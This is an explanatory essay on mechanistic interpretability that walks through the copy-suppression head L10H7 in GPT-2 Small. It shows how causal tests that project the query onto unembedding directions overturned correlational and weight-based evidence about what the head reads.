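# Red-teaming one's own interpretability hypotheses: how causal tests overturn correlational findings about attention heads

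## What does it mean to say that an attention head reads something?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what the network computes. Most of the work concerns language models, which take in text and output a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its predictions are good. Because nobody wrote the algorithm that results, researchers try to recover it from the weights, usually one component at a time. They have closely studied the *attention head*, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. A typical result is a claim about what a head *reads*, such as "this head responds to the token that the model is about to predict".

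Claims like this can look well supported and still be wrong. The head's behaviour may match the claim across thousands of texts, and a calculation from its weights may agree, even though the head is driven by something else that tends to occur alongside the claimed input. Changing the input and checking whether the head's behaviour changes as the claim predicts can expose the error. But first we need to define what a head's input is and what it means to change only part of it.

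*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "All's fair in love and war" to introduce a head in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that OpenAI released in 2019.

### The residual stream

A *transformer*, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, begins by turning each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. The vector then goes through the layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a block that works on one token position at a time. Each of these components takes the current vector as its input and adds its own output back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the *residual stream*. There is one stream per token position, and at any depth it is just a sum:

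x = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLPs

Because components only add to the residual stream, their contributions stay separable. A researcher can take the stream at the token "and", partway through the model, and compute exactly how much of it came from one MLP. Each contribution stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

A later component receives only the sum, though, and nothing in it marks which part is which. The same 768 numbers carry the current token's identity, its position, information fetched from other tokens and the beginnings of a prediction, all superimposed.

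### One attention head, step by step

Suppose the model has processed "All's fair in love and", which is six tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and is predicting the seventh. At the last position, "and", a single head does the following.

1. It multiplies the residual stream at "and" by a weight matrix W_Q. The result, 64 numbers long, is the *query*.
2. It multiplies the residual stream at each of the six positions, its own included, by another matrix W_K. This gives six *keys*.
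3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply matching entries, add up) and divides by 8, the square root of 64. That is the position's *attention score*.
4. The *softmax* function turns the six scores into six positive weights that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
5. A matrix W_V turns the residual stream at each position into a *value*. The head averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by a matrix W_O that brings it back to 768 numbers, and adds this output to the residual stream at "and".

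In an invented example where "love" has a score of 3 and the other five tokens have 0, the softmax gives "love" about 80% of the attention and the others 4% each. If the score for "love" drops to 1, its share falls to 35%. Adding 10 to all six scores leaves every share the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

An attention head "reads" a vector by applying a fixed matrix to it. The word is a figure of speech, as are "query" and "key", which suggest that one position asks the others a question.

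W_Q and W_K affect the outcome only through their product, W_QK. W_V and W_O likewise combine into W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call the two products the *QK circuit* and the *OV circuit*. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. Researchers can study the OV circuit alone by recording the attention weights in one run and holding them fixed in another. They can therefore understand very well what a head writes and still be wrong about why it attends where it does.

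### Reading as a claim about the score

Scaling aside, the score between the current position and an earlier one is

s = x_q W_QK x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the current position and x_k the residual stream at the earlier one. This function is *bilinear*: hold either vector fixed and s is linear in the other. It follows that if x_q is a sum of parts, s is a sum as well, with one term for each part. McDougall and colleagues use this to divide a score among the earlier heads and MLPs that contributed to the query. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, expand both sides at once, into pairs of *features*, meaning directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognisable properties of the text.

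If we fix the earlier position at "love", W_QK x_k is a fixed vector w, and the score is the dot product x_q·w. Saying that the head's query reads some property means that the part of x_q encoding that property determines this dot product, so changing the rest of x_q would leave the score roughly the same.

Each part's contribution depends on both how strongly the weights respond to its direction and how much of that direction the residual stream contains, so the direction with the largest weight may not contribute the most. Suppose w has a component of 4 along some direction u and 1 along a perpendicular direction v, while x_q contains 1 unit of u and 5 units of v. The score is 4×1 + 1×5 = 9, and v supplies more than half of it. Someone who looked only at the weights would say that the head reads u, because it is four times as sensitive to u as to v.

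The architecture slightly limits what a head can read. W_Q maps 768 numbers to 64, so at least 704 of the 768 dimensions have no effect on the query. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) locate high scores in still smaller subspaces, where features of the query and key align, but they write that the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

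Even a small subspace can carry several inputs at once. Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about an "Aunt Mary Sue" that broke off after a second "Aunt Mary", and the model supplied "Sue". The attention scores came partly from a "Mary" feature in the query matching a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Independently, features for the names of aunts and uncles matched in the query and key. The researchers call even this account a dramatic oversimplification. A hypothesis that named only one of these matches would be correct but would leave out much of what the head depends on.

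### From vectors back to tokens

After the last layer, the model turns the final residual stream vector into a prediction using the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which contains one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The dot product of the final residual stream with a token's vector is that token's *logit*, or raw score, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities. The vector for "love", called its *unembedding direction*, is therefore the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "love". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with a separate direct contribution from every head and MLP.

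Applying W_U before the last layer, a technique called the *logit lens*, shows which tokens the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers. At "and" in the running example, the lens shows "love" as a strong candidate, apparently because earlier components copy words that have already occurred. This suggests the hypothesis that when a later head attends from "and" back to "love", its query reads the unembedding direction of "love". McDougall and colleagues proposed something close to this for L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). They describe it as a head for *copy suppression*, meaning that it lowers the score of a token that the model is about to predict and that already appeared in the text.

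*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that matters downstream may never show up as a top-ranked token. In some models the lens hardly works. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on a sample text.

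One complication sits between the residual stream and every component that takes input from it. *LayerNorm* subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry:

LayerNorm(z) = γ × (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

Researchers can fold γ, β and the subtraction into the next weight matrix, but not the division, because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector. The division scales every vector to the same length before γ and β are applied. Strictly, then, x_q and x_k in the score formula are the residual streams after this rescaling.

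LayerNorm's rescaling matters when an experimenter deletes part of a vector. If the deletion leaves a tenth of the original length and LayerNorm recomputes its divisor, it scales the remainder up tenfold. The experimenter can instead freeze the divisor at its value from the normal run, as McDougall and colleagues did when they edited the query inputs of several heads.

### Cutting a vector in two

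Let u be a vector of length 1. Any vector x splits in exactly one way into a part along u and a part perpendicular to u:

x = (x·u)u + [x − (x·u)u]

The number x·u is the amount of u that x contains. A *keep-only projection* replaces x with (x·u)u. A *removal projection* subtracts (x·u)u from x, leaving only the part perpendicular to u. To apply either to the "love" hypothesis, one divides the unembedding vector for "love" by its length to get u, then projects the residual stream at "and" before it enters the head's query. Both projections also work with a subspace spanned by several directions in place of u.

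With the LayerNorm divisor frozen, the two projections split the score into two parts that add up to the original. The keep-only projection leaves (x_q·u)(u·w), and the removal projection leaves the rest. The attention weights don't split into a sum this way, because the softmax is nonlinear.

If the experimenter keeps only a single direction u and then recomputes LayerNorm, LayerNorm rescales the result to the same length whatever the size of x·u, so only the sign of x·u survives. A residual stream with a trace of "love" in it and one dominated by "love" would then yield the same query. A keep-only result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the experimenter recomputed LayerNorm.

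Removal projections are also used outside the study of single heads. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* describes iterative nullspace projection, using grammatical number as an example. The experimenter trains a *probe*, a simple classifier, to distinguish singular from plural using only the model's internal vector. The experimenter then removes the direction that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. Repetition is needed because several perpendicular directions may carry the same information. For the same reason, if deleting one direction causes no visible harm, the model may still use the information.

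### Replacing whole activations

Projections change part of a vector. Other interventions replace an entire *activation*, which is any vector the model computes while making its prediction.

*Mean ablation* replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. This removes whatever was specific to the current text, and it disturbs later layers less than setting the activation to zero would.

*Resample ablation* replaces an activation with the value it had on some other text. The substitute is a vector that the model actually produces, but it can also carry information from the other text.

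*Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one text into a run on another, to see which behaviour it carries over. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher saves an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and compares the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".

Usage varies. Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching. Ablation and patching differ mostly in purpose, since ablation is meant to destroy information and patching to transplant a particular piece of it.

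### Three kinds of evidence

*Correlational evidence* comes from unmodified runs. A researcher might collect many texts and find that the head attends strongly to an earlier token whenever the logit lens favours that token. Early work on transformers went no further, and often treated a map of attention weights as an explanation in itself. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two challenges to that view from 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often changed little.

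Probes have the same weakness. Millière and Buckner compare successful probing to throwing block letters into a pond and then working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but this doesn't show that the pond uses it.

*Weight-based evidence* is calculated from the model's weights without using any text. For the "love" hypothesis, one computes attention scores using a token's unembedding vector as a made-up query input and the early-layer representation of every token in the vocabulary as made-up key inputs. If tokens across the vocabulary each score highest with themselves, the QK circuit can do the matching that the hypothesis describes. The calculation doesn't show whether the residual stream at "and" looks like a pure unembedding vector. In the toy example above, it would give the sensitivities of 4 and 1 but not the amounts of 1 and 5.

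*Causal evidence* comes from intervening on the model during a run. It relies on the interventionist account of causation in philosophy. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Mean-ablating a head can show that the head matters to the model's predictions, but it cannot show what the head reads. For that, the experimenter has to alter x_q only where it enters that head's query and check whether the attention or the output changes.

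### How much of the effect survives

An experimenter who keeps only the hypothesised mechanism needs a number for how much of the head's work is still going on. The usual yardstick is *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another: it is zero when they agree, and it grows as the second gives less probability to outcomes that the first makes likely. Write D for the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions over many texts. Then

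effect recovered = 1 − D(mechanism kept) / D(head mean-ablated)

If mean-ablating a head gives a D of 0.020, and an intervention that keeps only the hypothesised mechanism gives 0.005, the effect recovered is 75%. It would be 100% if the intervention left the predictions unchanged, 0% if it changed them as much as ablating the head did, and negative if it changed them more. McDougall and colleagues call this quantity "effect explained" and compute it for the head's direct effect on the output, excluding its effects through later components.

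The percentage is a share of the change in predictions, not a share of texts, and texts on which the head has a large effect dominate both averages. KL divergence can also miss some of the head's effects, as McDougall and colleagues point out. If the correct next token is very improbable and the head changes its logit without making it probable, the model's loss (its penalty for mispredicting) changes noticeably, while the KL divergence barely changes.

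### Red-teaming a hypothesis

In security work, a red team attacks its own side's defences to find weaknesses. *Red-teaming a hypothesis* means looking for the experiment most likely to show that one's own explanation is wrong.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, researchers change components one at a time to get ideas. In confirmatory patching, they disrupt everything outside the proposed mechanism and check that the behaviour survives, as in causal scrubbing. Researchers who red-team a hypothesis also ask whether it would have passed the chosen test even if it were false.

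For the "love" hypothesis, a correlation between the logit lens and the head's attention is a weak test by this standard, since any signal that regularly accompanies the unembedding direction would produce the same correlation. A keep-only projection on the query is a much stricter test because it deletes everything in the residual stream at "and" except the hypothesized direction. If that direction is enough for the query, the head should still attend to "love" almost as much as before.

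## Why did researchers believe that head L10H7 reads the predicted token's unembedding?

Researchers first noticed L10H7 because it seemed to make the model less likely to give the right answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences that introduce two people and then mention one of them again. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits, one head at a time, with its contribution on a sentence about other people, and measured how far "Mary" still led "John". The lead shrank sharply for three heads but grew for L10H7 and L11H10, so these two heads were reducing it in a normal run.

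Both heads attend to names and lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. To check this from the weights, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP and multiplied it by the negative of the head's OV matrix, then by the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model hedge. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that, in prompts about countries, the same two heads mainly lower the probability of the country in the prompt.

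McDougall and colleagues wanted an account that would cover these narrow tasks and ordinary text as well. They called it copy suppression.

### Copy suppression, and the separate claim about the query

Copy suppression has three steps. In "All's fair in love and", they go as follows.

1. *Prior copying.* Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. At "and", they favour "love", which would give "All's fair in love and love".
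2. *Attention.* L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. *Suppression.* L10H7 writes a vector that points against the unembedding direction of "love". This lowers the logit for "love", and the correct continuation, "war", gains probability.

These steps describe when the head attends to a token and what happens next. They leave open which part of the residual stream at "and" produces the attention. The query hypothesis fills that gap: the head attends to an earlier token T *because* the residual stream at the current position contains T's unembedding direction. Write u_T for that direction, scaled to length 1, x_q for the residual stream at the current position, and w_T for W_QK x_k, the vector that the key at T supplies. Then the hypothesis is that

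score for T ≈ (x_q·u_T)(u_T·w_T)

and that the rest of x_q adds little. The relevant direction is different for each earlier token. The score for "love" should depend on how much of the "love" direction x_q contains, and the score for "fair" on how much of the "fair" direction it contains.

The hypothesis is attractive partly because x_q·u_T is, apart from scaling, the logit that the logit lens gives to T. If the hypothesis is right, researchers already know how to measure the head's query input, and a single quantity links the model's provisional prediction to the head's attention.

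Training could also plausibly produce such a head. Most words become more likely once they have occurred, so early heads may learn to copy them somewhat indiscriminately, and a later head can reduce the loss by correcting the excess. McDougall and colleagues found that subtracting L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident overall. They offered the correction of naive copying as one of three speculative theories, and suggested checking whether suppressing heads and copying appear at the same time during training.

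Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since followed such heads through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, using the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues. Early in training, heads that copy the repeated name ("John" in the example) pushed the 160-million-parameter model towards the wrong answer. At that stage, the head that makes that name less likely in the finished model gave the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention. Copying came before suppression, which fits the theory, at least in Pythia. This result doesn't show what the suppressing head's query reads.

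### Evidence from ordinary text

OpenWebText is an open-source replication of the data on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated L10H7 on this text and looked for the places where the loss rose most. The top 5% of completions accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. They sampled from these and counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

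- The logit lens, applied at the input to L10H7, placed a token from the context among the ten most likely next tokens.
- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled completions met all three. One example of copy suppression begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe". The incorrect candidate is another "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

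Chance can't explain a figure like this, because an arbitrary token from the vocabulary of 50,257 would almost never be among the ten that the head lowers most. But the sample is favourable, since it comes from the completions where the head helps most. Across the whole dataset, L10H7 increased the loss almost as often as it reduced it. The researchers used an ablation to select the completions, but the conditions themselves are correlational. They show that the prediction of a token, attention to it and suppression of it occur together.

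The researchers also found that L10H7 affects the loss mostly through its direct path to the logits. Ablating only that path raised the average loss by 0.0102, while ablating only the paths through later components raised it by 0.0016. They could therefore concentrate on what the head writes directly to the output.

### What the head writes

If L10H7 attends to only one position, and that position contains information about a single token, the head's output depends only on the OV circuit and the vector that represents that token.

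McDougall and colleagues represented each token by its *effective embedding*, which they computed by passing the token's embedding through the first MLP with attention switched off, so that neighbouring tokens couldn't affect the result. They write it MLP₀(W_E), where W_E is the matrix of embeddings. They didn't use the raw embedding, the vector with which the token enters the model, because GPT-2 Small seems to make little use of it after the first MLP. When they deleted it from the residual stream just after that MLP, the average loss over 3,000 documents went from 3.047 to 3.044, a slight improvement.

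The product W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E) is a 50,257 × 50,257 table. Each column gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The diagonal entry is the effect on the attended token itself, so it should be among the most negative in its column if the head suppresses whatever it attends to. For 84.70% of tokens it was among the ten most negative, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". Copying those just because they have occurred would rarely improve a model's predictions, so there may be nothing to suppress.

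This calculation uses constructed inputs, so the researchers also tested the head on real text. They collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 gave the earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of the pairs, that token was among the ten tokens that the head's direct effect suppressed most, which is close to the 84.70% calculated from the weights.

In 42% of the pairs, however, the attended token was among the ten but the head lowered some other token more. In nine out of ten of those cases, the other token was a close variant of the attended one, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another form of the same verb. When the head attends to "prisons", for instance, it may lower "prison" most. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a whole group of related tokens.

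### What the weights imply about the query

The QK calculation follows the same plan. The query input is the unembedding vector of a token T, as if the residual stream at the current position contained only a prediction of T. The key inputs are the effective embeddings of all 50,257 tokens. McDougall and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length to imitate LayerNorm and computed the table W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E). The row for T gives the attention score each possible earlier token would receive when the model predicts T.

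For 95.72% of the vocabulary, T itself had the highest score in the row. This is a demanding test because it compares T with every other token in the vocabulary, whereas in a real text T is compared only with the tokens present.

GPT-2 Small has *tied embeddings*, meaning that it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to turn vectors into logits at the end. The input vector for "love" is therefore closely related to the direction that raises the logit for "love". A head that attends from a second "love" back to a first "love", with no prediction involved, might also score well in the same calculation, so this explanation needed ruling out.

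To test whether L10H7 was just matching identical tokens, the researchers used effective embeddings as both queries and keys. Such a head should do well with these inputs, but L10H7 did much worse than it did with unembedding queries. The matching token's median rank was 1 with unembedding queries and between 64 and 79 with embedding queries, whether raw or effective. L3H0, which does attend to earlier copies of the current token, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for embedding queries and more than 1,900 for unembedding queries.

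The match also depended on the keys. With unembedding queries, L10H7's median rank was 1 when the keys were effective embeddings, but 166 when they were raw embeddings. So the effective embedding is closer to what the head's key side responds to.

McDougall and colleagues also ran the QK calculation, which uses no text, on every head in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model of the same family. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly suppressed the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

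This is very good weight-based evidence because it is specific to a particular kind of head, survives an obvious control, and carries over to a second model. But it measures how the head would respond to a pure unembedding vector, which x_q never is. For the OV circuit, the researchers could compare the calculation with real text and get a similar number. The same comparison is harder for the query, because a high attention weight on "love" looks the same whichever part of x_q produced it.

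The researchers had causal evidence that copying controls the head's attention. In the sentences about Mary and John, the *name mover heads* copy the right name to the output. McDougall and colleagues replaced the output that L10H7 receives from these heads with their output on a sentence about unrelated names. L10H7 then attended almost equally to the two names, with an average difference of 0.08. This shows that the name movers' output affects the query. But that output is a vector of 768 numbers, and the unembedding of "Mary" is only one direction in that 768-dimensional space. Replacing the whole vector can't show which part of it L10H7 was using.

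### Copy suppression-preserving ablation

In their main test, the researchers deleted everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, then measured how much of the head's effect was left. They called this *copy suppression-preserving ablation* (CSPA).

At any position, the head's output is a sum over the earlier tokens, Σ a_T r_T, where a_T is the attention weight on token T and r_T is the vector the head would write if it attended only to T. CSPA changes this sum as follows.

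1. Apply the logit lens at the current position and rank the tokens in the context by how strongly the model predicts each of them.
2. Keep r_T for the top 5% of these tokens and mean-ablate the rest. In a context of 400 tokens, 20 would survive.
3. Project each surviving r_T onto u_T, the unembedding direction of the same token, and discard the rest of the vector. If the result would raise the logit for T, discard that as well.
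4. Add up what remains, using the attention weights from the normal run.

Each surviving token therefore contributes

a_T × min(0, r_T·u_T) × u_T

In the running example, step 2 keeps "love" because the model strongly predicts it at "and". Step 3 then reduces the contribution from "love" to a single number, the amount by which the head lowers the logit for "love".

CSPA preserved 76.9% of the head's effect by a KL-based measure, though other metrics give different figures. In the 1% of completions where mean-ablating L10H7 changed the predictions most, CSPA preserved 88.1%. These figures are high for an ablation that removes nearly all of the head's output dimensions and 95% of the tokens it could attend to.

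Restricting only the source tokens, as in step 2, preserved 95.2%, while restricting only the output, as in step 3, preserved 81.1%. So most of the shortfall comes from restricting the output. Some of it is probably due to the related tokens, because if the head lowers "prison" when it attends to "prisons", a projection onto the "prisons" direction loses part of that effect.

These percentages need a comparison, because a head with a different function might also score well. McDougall and colleagues applied CSPA to all the heads in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 had the highest score, but many of the others scored above 50%. The 76.9% is still good evidence for copy suppression, though less striking than if unrelated heads scored close to zero.

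### What the ablation leaves untouched

The 95.2% figure means that tokens the model strongly predicts account for nearly all of the head's effect. This looks like direct support for the query hypothesis, but CSPA doesn't test whether the head finds those tokens by reading the prediction, because it never changes the query. The experimenter uses the logit lens to choose which tokens to keep, while L10H7 still computes its attention from the full residual stream. If "love" got 60% of the head's attention in the normal run, it still gets 60% under CSPA, whether or not the head was reading the prediction.

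Suppose head A's query depends only on the unembedding direction of "love", while head B's query responds weakly to that direction and strongly to another one, v, which earlier heads write whenever they copy "love". The query hypothesis is true of A but false of B. If the two directions always occur together in the same proportion, though, A and B can have identical attention weights on every text, and would then get the same CSPA score. Both could also pass the QK calculation, since B does respond to the unembedding direction when it is the only input.

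So the attention restriction is a causal test of *which earlier tokens matter*. It removes the contributions of all the others, and the model's predictions hardly change. But it gives only correlational evidence about *what the query uses*, because it shows only that the tokens that matter to L10H7 are also the ones that the logit lens ranks highly.

A head can look like a copy suppressor without reading a copying head's prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models trained to sort lists, in which one head copies tokens and another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head never receives the copying head's output, and something else in its input must drive its attention. L10H7 comes after the heads that copy, so it could read their predictions, but the list-sorting example shows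 that a pattern of attention and suppression is little evidence of what determines a head's query.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, find the same gap elsewhere in the field. They examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a mechanism. The papers used several kinds of score, including ablation effects, in place of an argument for identification. Lin and Liu write that "validation is not identification". For L10H7, the missing assumption would be that nothing else in the residual stream both accompanies the unembedding direction and affects the query.

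McDougall and colleagues knew that CSPA did not test whether the head reads the predicted token's unembedding. They describe its attention step as a filter "weaker than a weights-based projection", and say that their idealised QK calculation does not fully represent how the head works. They also ran a stronger test, in which they recomputed the attention weights after keeping only the unembedding directions in x_q, and most of the head's effect disappeared.

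## What happened when they kept only that direction in the head's query?

If L10H7 finds "love" by reading how strongly the model predicts "love", it shouldn't need anything else in the residual stream at "and". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head's query, only a quarter of the head's effect remained.

### One direction for each earlier token

The researchers changed the head's attention at each position as follows.

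1. For each earlier token T, they took the component of the residual stream x_q along T's own unembedding direction, (x_q·u_T)u_T, and discarded the rest.
2. They computed the attention score for T from this component.
3. They put the new scores through the softmax to get new attention weights.
4. They let the head write what it normally writes for each token, weighted by the new attention.

So there is no single projected query: as the hypothesis requires, each earlier token gets its own direction.

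The projection recovered 25% of the head's effect, compared with 95.2% for the attention restriction in CSPA, which left the query unchanged. With the projection, the attention weights have to come from the directions that the logit lens measures.

The normal score for token T is a_T + b_T, where a_T comes from T's unembedding direction and b_T from everything else in x_q. The projection sets every b_T to zero. Because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, this would not change the head's attention if b_T were the same for every earlier token. The large loss means that b_T varies between tokens and helps determine which of them the head attends to.

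"Everything else" is relative to T, so b_T can contain predictions of other tokens. When T is "love", b_T includes the parts of the unembedding directions of "loves" and "Love" that they don't share with the direction of "love". A failed projection therefore doesn't prove that the head uses information unrelated to predicted tokens.

The experiment overturned something the researchers had long believed. They later wrote that they had "only run experiments which also made it look like this was the case".

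The 25% is hard to judge because the researchers gave no comparison figure for other heads or for random directions. Under CSPA, many unrelated heads scored above 50%. In the 2024 version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues still described projection tests on other heads as ongoing. A head that spreads its attention almost evenly would also keep some of its effect, since it would still attend to the right token a little. So we can't read the 25% as the share of the query that the unembedding direction supplies.

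In the appendix on this test, the researchers don't say how they handled LayerNorm, which could have erased the size of each projected component and left only its sign. But they describe the test as studying how confident the predictions in the residual stream are, which makes sense only if the size of x_q·u_T affected the attention score.

### Related tokens and learned corrections

Many of the worst failures involved proper nouns. In these cases, the unmodified head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the head with the projected query did.

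A single direction can miss such words because GPT-2 often has several tokens for what a reader would call one word. For example, "VR" with a space before it and "VR" without one are different tokens with different unembedding directions. After the OpenWebText passage "SteamVR (formerly known as OpenVR), Valve's alternate", the model predicts "VR" with a space, and L10H7 attends back to a "VR" without one. "Berkeley" is also a single token after a space but splits into "Ber" and "keley" without one, and the head can attend to "keley" when the model predicts the whole word. In both cases, the projection keeps only the earlier token's direction, while the model is predicting a different token.

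The directions of related tokens overlap only partly. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where L10H7 attended to one token but most suppressed a related one, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between the two tokens' directions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) If the residual stream contained only one token's direction, projecting it onto the other's would shrink it by almost half.

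The researchers made two changes to the test. First, they replaced the single direction u_T with a subspace spanned by the unembedding directions of T and all its related tokens. They counted tokens as related if they differed in capitalisation, a leading space or a plural ending, shared a root, or came from different ways of splitting the same word. Second, they learned a scale α_T and a bias β_T for every token in the vocabulary:

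new score for T = α_T × (score from the subspace) + β_T

That is about 100,000 learned numbers. The effect recovered rose to 61% on text the researchers hadn't used for training, so the result doesn't just reflect memorised examples. They reported only the combined result, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the related tokens and how much from the learned numbers.

The scale makes the 61% harder to interpret as evidence about what the head reads. In the invented example, "love" has a score of 3, the other five tokens have 0, and "love" gets 80% of the attention. If 1 of the 3 comes from the unembedding direction and 2 from another direction that earlier heads always write alongside it, the projection leaves a score of 1, and the share for "love" falls to 35%. A scale of 3 then restores it to 80%, even though two thirds of the normal score came from the other direction.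 The bias can likewise stand in for any input whose contribution depends only on the identity of the earlier token.

So the 61% measures how well we can *predict* the head's attention from the strength of a prediction and the identity of the token. The share that the head actually takes from those directions could be lower. Even these generous corrections couldn't reproduce the remaining 39%. Some of it may come from related words that the rules don't cover, such as a person's first name and surname, and some from information that varies with the context and has little to do with how strongly the model predicts a particular word.

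### Projecting queries and keys separately

McDougall and colleagues also measured the change in attention directly. They took the 5% of completions where L10H7 was most useful and, in each, picked the two earlier tokens that received the most attention. When they projected the query input onto each token's unembedding direction, attention to that token fell a lot in many cases.

They ran a parallel test on the keys, keeping only the part of the key input along the token's effective embedding, the vector that had represented each token in their weight calculations. Attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21. The median change was −0.09, and in a quarter of cases attention fell by 0.19 or more. The weight calculations had therefore oversimplified the inputs to both the query and the key.

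For the keys, the researchers found a better approximation. They ran the model with each token attending only to itself and the marker at the start of the text, and recorded the residual stream just before L10H7. They call this the *context-free residual state*. Unlike the effective embedding, it includes what the next nine layers compute from the token alone, which is the main difference between the two. Projecting the keys onto this state changed attention by a median of −0.06. So some of what the effective embedding lacked is further processing of the token itself, and the rest presumably depends on the surrounding text. The researchers found no comparable replacement for the unembedding vector on the query side.

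These drops probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers had selected the tokens that received the most attention, so almost any disturbance would tend to lower those tokens' share. The removal test is more informative. For the same tokens, the researchers deleted the unembedding direction from the queries and kept everything perpendicular to it.

If L10H7 attended to some tokens for a reason entirely unrelated to the unembedding direction, those tokens would lose most of their attention in the keep-only test and almost none in the removal test. Few tokens showed this pattern. The losses in the two tests were correlated, so where attention depended more on the unembedding direction, it also tended to depend more on the rest of the query. We would expect this if the same earlier components write both parts.

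### What the name movers write besides the name

The sentences about Mary and John make it possible to trace both parts to their source. McDougall and colleagues took the difference between L10H7's attention scores for "Mary" and "John" and divided it among the components that produced it:

Δs = x_q W_QK (x_Mary − x_John)

Here x_q is the residual stream at the last position, and x_Mary and x_John are the residual streams at the first mention of each name. The largest contributions came from two of the three name movers, L9H9 and L9H6, on the query side and from the first MLP on the key side.

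The researchers then split each name mover's contribution into a part along the unembedding direction of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. For both heads, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more.

The unembedding direction is only one dimension out of 768, yet it supplies almost half of each name mover's main contribution. A randomly chosen direction would typically supply far less. The hypothesis was that the rest of x_q adds little, but in these sentences it adds slightly more than the unembedding direction does.

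The split also explains why the correlational evidence was misleading. A name mover writes both parts in a single output vector, so whenever it raises the logit for "Mary", it also writes the perpendicular signal.

McDougall and colleagues also intervened on this signal. They changed the name movers' output and passed to the queries of later heads only the part of the resulting change along the "Mary" direction, or only the part perpendicular to it. They froze the LayerNorm divisor. They also ablated L10H7's output because it affects L11H10, the other head that suppresses names in these sentences.

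The result was clearest for the *backup heads*, which begin copying the right name when the name movers stop. Deleting the "Mary" direction from the change made little difference to most of them, so they must respond to something in the perpendicular part. For L10H7 and L11H10, the researchers concluded that the name movers control copy suppression "only partly through the unembedding direction". The unembedding direction therefore matters more to the suppressing heads than to the backup heads, although both groups receive the same output from the name movers.

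### Adding more of the direction

One causal experiment gave the result that the query hypothesis predicts. McDougall and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position and added a multiple of L9H9's output to the copy. They computed the suppressing heads' queries from this copy, leaving the rest of the model's input unchanged. The larger the multiple, the more the heads attended to "Mary".

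The same thing happened when the researchers added only the part of L9H9's output along the "Mary" unembedding direction, whether they added it before or after LayerNorm and whether or not they froze the divisor. For the backup heads, the same edit didn't produce the predictable fall in attention they had expected.

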